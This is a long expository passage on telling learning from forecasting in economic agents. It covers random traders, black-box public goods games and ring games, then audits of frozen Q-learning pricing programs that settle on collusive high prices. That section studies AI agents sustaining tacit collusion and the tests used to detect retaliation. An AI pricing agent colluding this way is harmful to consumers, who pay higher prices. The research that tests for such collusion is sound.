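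In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced human traders with programs that made random bids and asks. These zero-intelligence traders didn't learn or model other traders. Their only restriction was a budget constraint that stopped buyers from paying more than the good was worth to them and sellers from accepting less than their cost. With that constraint, the traders achieved close to 100 per cent of the possible gains from trade.

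A small example shows how random traders can do so well. A seller whose cost is £50 asks for £55, and each buyer bids at random between zero and the value they place on the good. A buyer who values it at £100 bids enough 45 per cent of the time, while one who values it at £60 does so only about 8 per cent of the time. A buyer who values it at £40 can never buy it. The good usually goes to the person who values it most, although nobody is trying to bring that about.

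An efficient market is therefore almost no evidence that its traders forecast one another. But the same random traders do worse on other features of a market. Cliff and Bruten showed in *Zero is Not Enough* that when supply and demand are asymmetric, the traders' average price can be well away from the equilibrium price, and that the gap can be calculated in advance from the probabilities. Suppose every seller has a cost of £50, every buyer values the good at £100, and there are more sellers than buyers. Competition between sellers should push the price down to £50. Random traders will trade at prices scattered between £50 and £100, so their average price has to be above £50.

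If human traders in that market brought the price down to £50, they would be doing something the random programs cannot. But this need not be forecasting, since a seller who lowers her price whenever she fails to sell would also reach £50.

This design is weak because a null model may succeed due to a rule nobody had considered. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders’ Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicates Gode and Sunder's result and finds that it depends crucially on a previously unnoticed assumption about the trading rules. The budget constraint also makes the programs' behaviour a little more sensible, since it stops them from trading at a loss. Anyone who uses such a model should switch its rules off one at a time to see which produce the pattern.

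A market may be efficient without clever traders, but forecasting could still be useful to each trader. In *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*, Wright and Wellman took markets where zero-intelligence strategies were in equilibrium with one another. They used reinforcement learning to search a much larger set of strategies and found some that earned more.

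### Hiding the game from its players

In a public goods game, each member of a group receives some money and decides how much to put into a common fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund and shares it equally among the members. In a typical version, each coin a player contributes returns 0.4 coins to every member, including her. The group earns most if everyone contributes everything, but each player earns most by contributing nothing, whatever the others do, so she doesn't need to predict their choices to find her best move.

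Most people contribute anyway, but they contribute less as the game is repeated. *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation* (Burton-Chellew and West) compared 237 published games and found that contributions started at 49 per cent on average and fell by 2.4 percentage points a round.

The usual explanation for the decline in contributions is disappointed cooperation. People are willing to contribute if they expect others to, but they start out too optimistic and contribute less as they lower their expectations. The rival explanation is that many players are confused at the start and gradually learn from their own payoffs that contributing loses money.

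To separate the two, *Learning in a black box* (Nax, Burton-Chellew and colleagues, 2016) hid from participants that they were playing a game with other people. Each round, participants received 40 coins and could put any number into a "black box", which would return an uncertain number of coins. The computer placed them in groups of four and paid them according to the rules of a public goods game, but they saw only what they put in and what they earned. Because they did not know that other people were involved, they could not forecast what those people would do or be disappointed by them.

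Burton-Chellew and West (2022) describe the original comparison in *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games*. Contributions by black-box players were largely indistinguishable from those by players who knew the game and saw what their groupmates gave. Both sets of contributions began at 40 to 50 per cent and fell to about 15 per cent.

#### Not needed and not used

This result shows that players did not need a model of other people to produce the decline, because players who could not have had one produced it too. The informed players may still have used one, reaching 15 per cent by lowering their expectations of one another round after round, while the black-box players got there by trial and error. Burton-Chellew and West accept that the similarity did not confirm payoff-based learning among informed players. They argue that anyone who rejects that explanation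 must assume that those players understood the game perfectly and that the matching totals were a coincidence.

That argument provides some evidence, but its strength depends on how unlikely the coincidence is, and many processes could produce a gradual decline from a starting point near one half. To show that informed players did not use a model of others, an experimenter would have to change something that matters only to people who have such a model, and find that the informed players do not react.

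A second approach looks for traces of trial and error in individual choices. Nax and colleagues found several among 236 participants. The figures here are for people who played the black box before any other version.

| | After their payoff fell | After it rose or stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the same contribution | 23% | 33% |
| Average size of a change, if they made one | 11.4 coins | 9.2 coins |
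| Returned to their old contribution after trying a new one | 21% | 8% |

Players also tended to keep changing their contributions in a direction that had raised their payoff, and to reverse direction when it had not. Nax and colleagues found broadly the same habits among players who knew the rules and saw their groupmates' contributions, and concluded that some of them still behaved as if they were in a black box.

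For informed players, though, the same habits have another possible cause. A player's payoff tends to fall when her groupmates give less, so a player who reacts to her groupmates will also seem to react to her payoff. One of the habits was also weaker among informed players. In the black box, players who had cut their contribution were more likely to cut it further if their payoff had not fallen. Among informed players this tendency was small and not statistically significant, though a confused learner needs it more than any other habit to end up contributing nothing.

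*Payoff-based learning explains the decline in cooperation in public goods games* (Burton-Chellew, Nax and West, 2015) compared several rules and found that one aimed at raising the player's own income best explained individual behaviour. Players who could see the consequences of cooperation more clearly showed no conditional cooperation.

#### How much a player can learn from her payoff

The learning explanation also makes a prediction about speed. Trial and error works only if a player can see the effect of her own choice, and her groupmates' contributions can easily swamp it. Let m be the return to a player on each coin she contributes, N the size of the group, and 1 the amount each player starts with. Contributing everything costs her 1 − m, while the others can add as much as m(N − 1) to her payoff. For m below 1, Burton-Chellew and West measure her influence over her own payoff as

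influence = (1 − m) / ((1 − m) + m(N − 1))

They then ran black-box games with different amounts of influence.

| Group size | Return per coin | Influence | Contributions after 16 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 | 43% | 15% |
| 12 | 0.4 | 12% | Just over 50% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 11% | Just over 50% |

Players with little influence learned slowly, though they had appeared to learn nothing. Participants in the 2022 experiments unknowingly played with computer programs that chose at random. Their final contributions in the two harder games were close to half after 16 rounds and around 30 per cent after 40.

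In the 237 published games, whose players knew the rules, declines were also faster where players had more influence. This is better evidence about informed players than the matching totals are, because disappointed cooperation does not obviously explain why the decline would depend on influence. However, the studies being compared differed in other ways, though the analysis accounted for some of these differences, including how much players saw of one another's behaviour.

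The black box also has a weakness. Participants don't know about the other players or the payoff rule, so if they had behaved differently from informed players, it would have been hard to say which missing knowledge was responsible.

### The dispute over confusion

These findings have been controversial from the start. Camerer (2013) replied to an early paper in this line of work, arguing in *Experimental, cultural, and neural evidence of deliberate prosociality* that evidence from different treatments, cultures and the brain supports the view that people are prosocial rather than mistaken. Others have objected that a black box is a different game, so people may behave differently in it for unknown reasons.

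In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) answered the second objection by explaining the ordinary game to all 616 participants and varying only what they saw after each of nine rounds. Contributions fell from 49 to 18 per cent in groups that saw only their own payoffs, and from 47 to 29 per cent in groups that saw only what their groupmates gave.

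The most telling comparison was between players who saw only information about their groupmates and players who also saw payoffs. A player who knows the rules and the group's contributions can calculate her payoff, so seeing it should make no difference. Yet contributions fell 1.5 percentage points per round faster among players who saw payoffs. This reaction makes sense for someone learning from her payoffs, but not for a conditional cooperator who understands the game.

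Their evidence that players made no use of information about others is weaker. Contributions fell 0.9 points a round faster in groups that saw their groupmates' choices than in groups that saw nothing, but the difference was not significant. Only 21 groups saw nothing, and the confidence interval runs from 0.45 points slower to 2.17 points faster, so the effect of social information could be as large as the effect of payoffs.

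Earlier estimates also allowed for both explanations. In *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2008) withheld the information subjects needed to understand the game and estimated that learning while confused accounts for 41 per cent of the change in contributions in the standard version. They regard this as a lower bound.

If confusion causes people to contribute, explaining the best strategy should stop them. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023) tested this with 93 students in groups of three in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*. About half read an extra paragraph explaining that contributing nothing maximises a player's own income whatever the others do. They contributed an average of 7.5 of their 20 points over ten rounds, compared with 9.1 among the rest, and the difference was not significant.

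The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 3.4 points or more, so confusion could still have a moderate effect. The extra paragraph may not have reduced confusion much, because students who read it did not score significantly better on the comprehension questions. Even so, the students gave away more than a third of their money after reading that doing so would cost them, which is hard to explain by misunderstanding alone.

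Researchers later disagreed about how to measure confusion. Guangrong Wang and colleagues let people play only after they had answered every question in a quiz correctly, and reported that no more than 4 per cent then misunderstood the game. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, pointed out that in one of the two experiments 74 per cent of those who had passed the quiz still got a different question wrong. That question, from Burton-Chellew's earlier work, was whether a player who wants to earn as much as possible should base her contribution on what the others give. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, added that without a comparison group given a shorter quiz, nobody could tell whether the long one had reduced confusion. Wang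 and colleagues, in *Reply to Strømland et al*, answered that experimenters should minimise confusion instead of using it to explain cooperation, and made the same argument in their *Reply to Fosgaard and Wengström*.

Advice to minimise confusion is sensible for future experiments, but it does not show what caused the decline in past ones. Overall, the evidence suggests that learning from payoffs causes a good part of the decline and that some people also contribute deliberately.

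Players who are confused about the game can still forecast what others will do. In Burton-Chellew and Guérin's study, only a quarter of participants knew that the income-maximising contribution does not depend on what others do. The rest had a selfish reason to forecast their groupmates' choices, even though the forecast was of no use to them. So evidence that players misunderstood the game does not show that they were reinforcement learners.

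### Changing only someone else's payoffs

The public goods experiments show that it is hard to prove players are not using a model of others. Proving that they are is easier, because a single reaction that requires predicting others' choices is enough. Terri Kneeland's *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality* (2015) uses ring games, in which each player's payoff depends on her own choice and that of the next player in the ring.

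A ring of three players shows how this works. Ann, Ben and Cal each choose left or right, once and at the same time. Ann earns £10 if she and Ben both choose left, £8 if both choose right, and nothing if they differ. Ben's payoffs depend on Cal in the same way. Cal's payoff depends only on his own choice. In the first game, left pays him £10 and right pays £5. In the second game, these amounts are swapped, while Ann's and Ben's payoffs stay as they were.

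Cal should switch from left to right whatever he believes about the others. Ben should switch only if he looks at Cal's payoffs and expects Cal to follow them. Ann should switch only if she expects Ben to reason this way. If each participant plays both games in all three positions, the positions in which they switch indicate how many steps of reasoning they take.

| Steps of reasoning about others | As Cal | As Ben | As Ann |
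|---|---|---|---|
| None | Switches | Stays with left | Stays with left |
| One | Switches | Switches | Stays with left |
| Two | Switches | Switches | Switches |

A reinforcement learner in Ben's position has no reason to switch, since his own payoffs and his past haven't changed. But if the players repeated the second game and saw their earnings, Cal's switch would leave Ben with nothing until Ben switched too, and Ben's switch would then do the same to Ann. All three could end up on the right by trial and error, so Kneeland's subjects made their choices without feedback.

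Her rings had four players. About 93 per cent of subjects followed their own payoffs when they did not need to forecast anyone else's choice. About 71 per cent took at least one step of reasoning about another player, forecasting that player's choice from their incentives. About 44 per cent took at least two steps, also considering what that player would expect of someone else, and 22 per cent took three.

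These figures depend on the assumption that people who reason only one step ignore changes two steps away. Mistakes can also look like reasoning, although someone choosing at random in the three-person example would produce the complete two-step pattern only once in 64 attempts on average.

A failure to switch is harder to interpret, because ring games can miss forecasts that aren't based on other players' incentives. If Ben thinks Cal is equally likely to go left or right, he expects an average of £5 from left and £4 from right, so he chooses left in both games. He has made a forecast without considering Cal's incentives. A belief learner would also fail the test, because without feedback it has no past choices to learn from.

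They also make those incentives unusually easy to see. Showing people a payoff table for every player encourages them to reason about one another in a way that voting at a polling station does not. Someone who performs well can forecast what others will do from their incentives, but she may not bother to in an election.

### Removing feedback

If participants play only once, or play several rounds without seeing any results, they can't learn from payoffs in the experiment. Any sensible response to other players' incentives must then come from reasoning or from something the participants brought with them.

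Burton-Chellew and Guérin's groups that received no feedback are a useful check on how well this works. Each participant played one round with computer programs that chose at random before the nine rounds with other people, and another afterwards. Contributing to a fund shared with computers helps nobody, yet 82 per cent of participants did so in the first computer round. The average contribution, including those who gave nothing, was 41 per cent. Participants who received no feedback during the nine rounds gave about 9 percentage points less in the second computer round.

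The players had therefore learned even without feedback. Burton-Chellew and Guérin suggest that they may have used the time to think and to reread the instructions, which were always available. Reinforcement does not explain the learning, since they saw no payoffs. They also need not have formed a view of the other players, because they could have worked out from the payoff rule alone that contributing did not pay. So behaviour that changes without feedback is evidence of thinking, but not necessarily of thinking about others.

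Past experience is a more serious difficulty, since a voter may already have a habit of turning out for close races. A one-shot experiment rules out learning during the experiment, but not before it. An unfamiliar task reduces the problem, because old habits are less likely to produce the right answer. To look like strategic reasoning in Kneeland's design, a habit would also have to make subjects choose differently in two games where their own payoffs were identical, and only when the change in another player's payoffs made switching worthwhile.

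## Testing trained agents with learning switched off

Burton-Chellew and Guérin's players learned something even when they saw no results. A researcher can prevent this in a trained AI agent by switching off its learning. The agent then follows a frozen policy, a fixed rule for choosing, which the researcher can copy, place in any situation and pair with any partner.

Economists have done this most thoroughly with programs that set prices. Two such programs often settle on high prices, and when one cuts its price the other cuts too, as if each could predict that undercutting would start a price war. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) describes a real-world finding by Assad and colleagues that margins rose by 28 per cent in German petrol markets with two stations once both had adopted pricing software, while prices in local monopolies did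 not change. Such data show that competition weakened, but they cannot show whether the programs were deterring each other from cutting prices.

### Two programs that set prices

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two firms selling similar products. In each period, both firms simultaneously choose one of 15 prices. If each firm cared only about its current profit, both would charge about 1.47, the competitive price. Their joint profit is highest at about 1.93, the monopoly price.

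Each firm uses Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with a row for every pair of prices the firms might have charged last time (15 × 15, or 225 rows) and a column for each price it could charge now. Each entry estimates the total profit from charging that price in that situation, with later profits counting for less. After each period the program updates only the entry it has just used:

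new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit + δ × best entry in the next row)

In the main simulations the learning rate α is 0.15, and δ, the weight on the next period relative to the current one, is 0.95. The program either charges the price with the highest entry in its row or picks one at random to gain experience. It chooses at random 67 per cent of the time after 100,000 periods and 2 per cent of the time after a million.

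Suppose the entry for undercutting the rival is 6. The program undercuts and earns 0.37, more than usual. But low prices have tended to follow such cuts, so the best entry in the next row is only 5.6. The entry for undercutting becomes 0.85 × 6 + 0.15 × (0.37 + 0.95 × 5.6), or 5.95. The program is now slightly less inclined to undercut, although it has made no forecast of its rival's behaviour.

A Q-learner is therefore a reinforcement learner with separate habits for separate situations, like the voter with one propensity for close polls and another for lopsided ones. No experiment is needed to determine whether it forecasts. The dispute is over whether the finished table contains a rule that makes undercutting unprofitable by punishing it. Because researchers can read every entry in the table, they can check how well the usual behavioural tests detect such a rule.

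### The forced price cut

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions, each lasting until neither program's preferred prices had changed for 100,000 periods. On average the firms earned 85 per cent of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made. The researchers then made one program cut its price for one period and let both follow their learned policies afterwards.

The rival cut its price too. In sessions that had settled at 1.78, it dropped its price by about 13 per cent, to roughly 1.54, however large the original cut. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The program that had cut first lost more in the price war than it had gained from the cut, leaving its discounted profit 3 to 4 per cent lower. The cut was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases.

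Calvano and colleagues interpreted this as punishment followed by forgiveness, and they had reasons to reject the idea that prices were just returning mechanically. After a small forced cut, both programs cut further before recovering, which seems odd for a system that is just drifting back to its resting point. Programs without memory of past prices, which cannot punish, charged nearly competitive prices. So did programs that gave little weight to future profit, which the threat of a later price war would not deter. The punishment interpretation is still in use, as in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), which describes its Q-learning program as one that punishes deviations.

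### The same return without a threat

A smaller version of the market shows why a forced price cut can mislead. *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) allows only two prices, the competitive price and the monopoly price. Each firm earns 0.338 per period if both charge the monopoly price and 0.223 if both charge the competitive price. A firm that undercuts alone earns 0.368, and its rival earns 0.118.

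The table compares two pairs of policies for firms A and B. In the first, both firms follow win-stay, lose-shift, charging the high price after their prices matched and the low price after their prices differed. Den Boer and colleagues constructed the second pair as a counterexample.

| Last prices (A, B) | Next prices, win-stay lose-shift | Next prices, counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| High, high | High, high | High, high |
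| Low, high | Low, low | Low, low |
| High, low | Low, low | High, high |
| Low, low | High, high | High, high |

Suppose a researcher makes A cut its price once. In each pair, both firms charge the low price in the next period and the high price in the one after. A gains 0.030 from the cut and then loses 0.115, so the cut is unprofitable. Both pairs therefore pass the test that Calvano and colleagues used.

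The pairs behave differently only when B cuts its price. Under win-stay, lose-shift, A responds with a low price, and B cannot gain from any pattern of undercutting. In the counterexample, A keeps charging the high price. B could earn 9 per cent more by undercutting A in every period, and the high prices last only because B's policy never does so.

Q-learners sometimes learn to punish. In den Boer and colleagues' two-price simulations, both firms ended up with win-stay, lose-shift in 41 per cent of runs. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) also found this strategy among the most successful programs in a simple market. But in more than half of den Boer and colleagues' runs, the final policies were not best responses to each other, and overall both firms charged the high price about 75 per cent of the time. A good share of the high prices therefore did not depend on a working punishment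 scheme. With two prices, the researchers could check all 256 possible pairs of policies. With 15 prices, the number of pairs has 530 digits, so they would have to test the pairs that training produces.

### An audit of 1,024 frozen pairs

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in the 15-price market for two million periods and then switched off their learning. They measured prices with a collusion index that is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. The index averaged 0.668, which corresponds to a price of about 1.78.

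They first repeated the forced price cut. The rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and both firms returned to their earlier prices, or to the same cycle of prices, in 1,006. The original finding therefore replicated.

#### A forced price rise

Next they made one program raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs the rival cut its price in response, on average to about 1.51, before both prices recovered. One might not expect this from a rival that was enforcing high prices. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, had already found that price rises set off price wars.

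This result is awkward for the punishment reading but does not refute it. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, pointed out that grim trigger, the textbook punishment strategy, also reacts to price rises. It charges an agreed price until someone departs from it in either direction, then charges the competitive price for ever. They still found it puzzling that programs would learn such a response by trial and error. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that a genuine punisher could react to price rises.

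#### One resting pattern

When two frozen policies depend only on the last pair of prices, each of the 225 situations always leads to the same next one, so prices must eventually settle at a fixed pair or in a repeating cycle. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso followed all 225 starting points for every pair of agents. In 914 pairs of agents, or 89 per cent, every starting point led to the same fixed prices or cycle. Those agents' prices would recover after any disturbance, so the recovery is not evidence of why the rival cut its price.

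Calvano and colleagues had found almost the same thing in 2020. In 92 per cent of their sessions, prices returned to the long-run level from every starting point. They took this as a sign that the programs had learned to restart cooperation, but the other team interprets it differently.

To see how much of the recovery came from training, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran a null model, as Bendor and colleagues had done for voters. They filled 1,024 pairs of tables with random numbers and applied the same forced cut.

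| | Trained pairs | Random tables |
|---|---|---|
| Returned exactly after a forced cut | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| Average periods until the return | 5.1 | 14.1 |
| Starting points leading to the main resting pattern | 99.3% | 77.5% |

A return is only 1.4 times as likely from a trained pair as from a pair of random tables, so it is weak evidence even that the programs have learned anything. Training clearly makes the return faster, but a fast return need not involve a threat. The random tables are also an imperfect null model, because they show the effect of the table format alone, not the effect of reward training on agents that cannot punish. Trained agents that cannot see their rival's price would be a more demanding comparison.

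The price war could be left over from early training. As the programs experiment less, they visit fewer rows of their tables, and many entries in the other rows date from when the rival was choosing largely at random. Den Boer and colleagues calculated that the best price against a random rival is about 1.58, well below the usual resting price. A disturbance moves the pair into these rarely visited rows, so some drop in price is likely even if neither program has learned to punish. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because after a forced cut the rival's price fell further, to about 1.47 on average.

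#### Hand-built punishers

A test that finds no punishment is more convincing if the agents were able to punish. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso therefore wrote two punishing policies by hand, using the same table of 225 rows and 15 columns as the learned policies. One charged the competitive price whenever the rival's last price had been too low, and otherwise cooperated. The other, once triggered, never returned to cooperation. Faced with a scripted rival that undercut for five periods, the first punished for exactly five periods and the second punished permanently. The table was therefore large enough to represent punishment, so its size does not explain why the learned policies lacked it.

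This positive control could be more informative if the hand-built policies also went through the other tests. For example, two copies of the forgiving policy would not reproduce the published price war. After one forced cut, they would alternate forever, each punishing the other's last low price in turn. A version of win-stay, lose-shift for 15 prices makes a better control. It charges its usual high price if both firms charged that price last period or if both charged the competitive price, and otherwise it charges the competitive price. After a forced cut, two copies both charge the competitive price for one period and then return to the high price together.

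They also respond to a forced rise in exactly the same way, and all 225 starting points lead them back to the same high price. This pair punishes undercutting effectively, yet its results on both tests would look like those of the pairs in the audit. The two tests show that the forced cut is poor evidence of punishment, but not that punishment is absent. To show that it is absent, the researcher has to change the partner or calculate what a better deviation would earn.

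### Changing the partner

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso first paired each trained agent with a scripted grim-trigger partner. They started both at a high price, because from a random start the partner would have punished immediately and behaved just like a firm that always charges the competitive price. The partner would have kept its price high indefinitely if the agent had done the same, but 1,577 of the 2,048 agents (77 per cent) undercut it within four periods and never went back to cooperating.

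The agents could not know their partner's rule until they had broken it. An agent that knew the rule would not have undercut its partner, but even a good forecaster might undercut a stranger once to see what happens. The starting price may also have been unfamiliar to agents that had settled at a different one. The result is good evidence that most agents had no general habit of keeping prices high, but much weaker evidence about whether they could have anticipated punishment from a partner they knew.

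The partner swap is a more natural test because each agent has learned to keep prices high with its original partner. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso randomly matched agents from different training runs 2,000 times, with learning still off. The collusion index fell from 0.669 with the original partners to 0.134 with new ones. An index of 0.134 is equivalent to a price of about 1.53.

The failure to transfer came mainly from how each agent responded when prices were not at their usual level. Differences in the usual level itself could explain some of it. Two copies of the 15-price win-stay, lose-shift policy that were used to different high prices would alternate between those prices and the competitive one, losing about half of their index. But when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched agents whose original pairs had settled at the same price, the index was still only 0.138.

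Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, had run the same kind of swap in a 20-price version of the market. When agents changed partners between pairs that differed only in the random numbers used in training, pricing fell to competitive levels on average. If the new partner also had different costs, their profit-based collusion index fell by 72 per cent on average. They concluded that the agents had overfitted, meaning they had adapted so closely to one partner's quirks that their policies were of little use with another.

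#### Passing a swap without seeing the partner

Eschenbaum and colleagues then trained agents that could see only their own last price. In some versions of the market, particularly those with higher costs, these agents also learned to charge high prices, and they kept charging them when paired with new partners. Because the agents had no information about their partners, they could not have been modelling them, and a new partner could not affect their prices.

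An agent can therefore pass a partner-swap test by ignoring its partner. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) describes a related case in which programs learn to follow their own price cuts with a period of low prices, whatever the rival does. This "self-punishment" makes undercutting unprofitable without any retaliation from the rival. To distinguish a robust response from indifference, a researcher should also vary the new partner's behaviour and check that the agent responds sensibly.

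#### Turning learning back on

A failed swap shows how a frozen policy performs with a new partner, but not what the agent could work out about that partner if it were still learning. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues swapped partners with learning on and random experiments off. The profit gain fell from 85 to about 20 per cent, then rose quickly. The new pairs settled in less than a tenth of the time the original training had taken, though at a somewhat lower profit. Eschenbaum and colleagues also found that high prices largely came back if the agents kept updating their tables.

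This recovery isn't evidence of forecasting either, since Q-learners recover by trial and error. It took tens of thousands of periods, during which a real firm would have lost money. Frozen tests are the better guide to a product that a company trains in advance and then leaves alone, while tests with learning on are better for one that keeps updating. A careful evaluation would report both results and how many periods the agents took to recover.

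### What a better deviation would earn

Punishment works only if the agents cannot do better by deviating. The forced cut tests a single deviation, after which the agent returns to its learned policy, whereas the best-response gain covers every possible plan.

To calculate it, the researcher freezes the partner's table. The partner then behaves like a fixed part of the environment, whose reaction to any pair of prices is known. For each of the 225 situations, the researcher looks for the price that maximises

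profit now + δ × value of the next situation

and repeats the calculation with the updated values until they stop changing, a method called dynamic programming. This gives the highest profit any plan could earn against that partner. The gain is the percentage by which it exceeds the profit from the agent's existing policy.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirmed that the one-period cut was unprofitable in 946 of 1,024 pairs, or 92 per cent. On average, it gained 0.035 immediately and lost a discounted 0.208 later. But the best available plan would have raised an agent's profit by 17.5 per cent on average, and by up to 94 per cent. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already playing a best response, and both agents were doing so in only one pair.

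The two results are compatible because the agent's own later prices cause part of its loss after a forced cut. After the cut, the agent goes back to following its table and often keeps its price low, which prolongs the price war. It could do better by choosing each later price to suit the partner's reaction, and it might then never return to the old price. In den Boer and colleagues' counterexample, B profits by undercutting in every period.

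These figures are hard to reconcile with the 2020 paper. Calvano and colleagues reported there that both programs were playing best responses in about half of their sessions, and that the average loss from not doing so was only 0.2 per cent. They concluded that even a very clever opponent could hardly exploit the programs. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier calculation considered changing one price at a time, in situations the pair reached, and assumed that the agent would follow its old policy afterwards. That would miss plans that depart from the policy repeatedly. They also trained five pairs until the pairs met the original stopping rule, and the average gain was still 10.4 per cent. Five pairs are too few to settle the disagreement, and running the newer calculation on the policies from the original 1,000 sessions would be a better test.

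The 15-price win-stay, lose-shift policy shows how much each test can contribute. The middle column shows how two copies of the policy would behave, worked out from their rule and the profits in this market.

| Test | Two effective punishers | Pairs in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Forced price cut | Price war, then recovery | Rival cut its price in 1,013 of 1,024 |
| Forced price rise | Price war, then recovery | Rival cut its price in 960 of 1,024 |
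| Every starting point leads to one resting pattern | Yes | Yes in 914 of 1,024 |
| Swap between pairs with the same usual price | No loss | Index falls to 0.138 |
| Best-response gain | None | 17.5% on average |

Only the last two tests distinguish the audited pairs from effective punishers. The swap is less conclusive, because genuine punishers from different runs might have learned different ways of punishing and misread one another. The best-response gain doesn't have this problem, since it is measured against the partner an agent trained with.

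This standard is demanding because the calculation uses complete knowledge of the partner's table, which no real competitor would have. A price war that deters every deviation a rival is likely to think of could keep prices high in practice, even if a perfect plan would defeat it. Training a new agent against the frozen partner would give a more realistic figure, because it would show how much a rival could gain from experience alone.

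### The case for genuine collusion

In a 2023 paper, Calvano and colleagues distinguished genuine collusion, in which the prospect of retaliation keeps prices high, from spurious collusion, in which prices stay high only because the programs have not learned that undercutting is profitable. They argued that the way programs experiment largely determines which kind develops.

They compared two ways for pricing programs to experiment, in a market where both firms sold the same product at a cost of 1 and customers would pay up to 2. Some programs tried prices at random. Others started with unrealistically high estimates for every price, so they tried each one and found that it earned less than estimated. Without memory, the random experimenters settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost, while the optimistic programs settled on much higher prices, which punishment could not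 have supported. With memory, the random experimenters charged competitive prices when they gave little weight to the future, and earned more than 80 per cent of the monopoly profit when they gave it enough.

This is good evidence that the random experimenters' high prices depend on memory and patience, as a punishment scheme would. But other arrangements also depend on memory and patience. Eschenbaum and colleagues' agents remembered only their own prices, so they could not have learned to retaliate against a rival. The pattern across treatments also holds only on average, and the best-response gain shows that nearly all of the audited pairs had missed at least one profitable plan.

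Later theory explains how that can happen. *Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2026) proved that Q-learners starting with empty tables can become locked into a high price with positive probability. If every firm charges that price throughout the experimental phase, none finds out that undercutting is more profitable. The same argument works for the competitive price. The proof relies on one very particular sequence of choices, so it shows that lock-in is possible but not how common it is. The paper also identifies tables that do produce punishment, including grim trigger.

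Banchio and Mantegazza, as summarised by Calvano and colleagues, found another way for programs to reach high prices, by studying programs without memory in a prisoner's dilemma. When two such programs experiment little and update one estimate at a time, their errors can become linked, and they keep returning to cooperation although neither can punish the other. Programs that update every estimate at once, including those for prices they did not charge, are less prone to this. In the terms used for voters, these programs are counterfactual learners, and they would compete where reinforcement learners, which update one estimate at a time, drift into high prices.

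On balance, the forced cut is now only weak evidence of punishment. The price wars still have some significance, because retaliation makes a single cut unprofitable in most pairs. But the audited agents mostly did not deter the most profitable deviations, and their prices stayed high largely because neither agent tried them.

#### How far the result extends

The audit covers one market, with one pattern of demand and a table small enough to examine completely. Its main population trained for a fixed two million periods, with prices reset to random values every 10,000 periods. The five pairs trained under the original rule had a smaller best-response gain, and longer training might reduce the gain further.

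The collusion index also depends on how many prices firms can choose from. With two million periods of training, it fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.24 with 100. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso take this as support for their explanation, since the same amount of experience is spread over many more rows. But Calvano and colleagues, who trained until behaviour was stable, found that firms with 100 prices still made 70 per cent of the extra profit a cartel would make. This suggests that some of the fall in the index reflects unfinished training, although the index is based on prices and Calvano and colleagues' measure is based on profits.

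Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2026), in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, tested several other learning programs that learn only from the profit each price brings. Most converged to competitive prices. The main exception was UCB, which favours prices it has tried less often. It kept prices high only when a few sellers all used the same version. UCB cannot punish rivals, because it ignores their past prices. High prices alone are therefore even weaker evidence of punishment than the forced cut.

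### Looking inside larger agents

A deep reinforcement learning agent chooses actions with a neural network instead of a table, so researchers can't read its policy row by row. They can still force it to deviate, swap its partner and compare it with an untrained network. An exact best response is usually too hard to compute, but they can train a new agent against the frozen one, much as Wright and Wellman used reinforcement learning to find better trading strategies. The new agent's gain is a lower bound on what a best response would gain, because a better strategy may exist.

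Freezing a network with memory stops its parameters from changing, but the agent can still use what it has seen during the current episode. Weis and colleagues' agents adapted to unfamiliar opponents within an episode in this way. A partner swap can therefore test what such an agent infers about a stranger, provided the episode is long enough for the agent to learn something.

These agents do not write out their reasoning as language models do, but researchers can search their networks for information about partners. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier like those Mon-Williams and colleagues used to predict a partner's speed from a network's memory. In *Do Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Model Intentions?* (2018), Matiisen and colleagues trained agents to spread out to cover several landmarks. A probe of one agent's network could predict which landmark another agent would end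 up covering. But the agents had also developed preferences for particular landmarks, and they generalised poorly when the researchers replaced some of their partners with agents with fixed goals.

A successful probe shows that the agent's network contains information, but not that the agent uses it. If a partner nearly always goes to the same landmark, the network may encode the partner's destination while the agent just goes to its own favourite. Mon-Williams and colleagues' cooking agents provide better evidence of use, because they reassigned the work when their partner's strengths changed. But they could have been reacting to something else that changed at the same time, such as a growing pile of unserved soup.

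Researchers can test whether an agent uses information inside its network by editing that information and watching what the agent does. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush and colleagues used probes to find what looked like plans in an agent that solved Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and showed that altering those plans changed its behaviour. Sokoban has only one player, so the experiment is evidence that the method works, but not that agents model one another.

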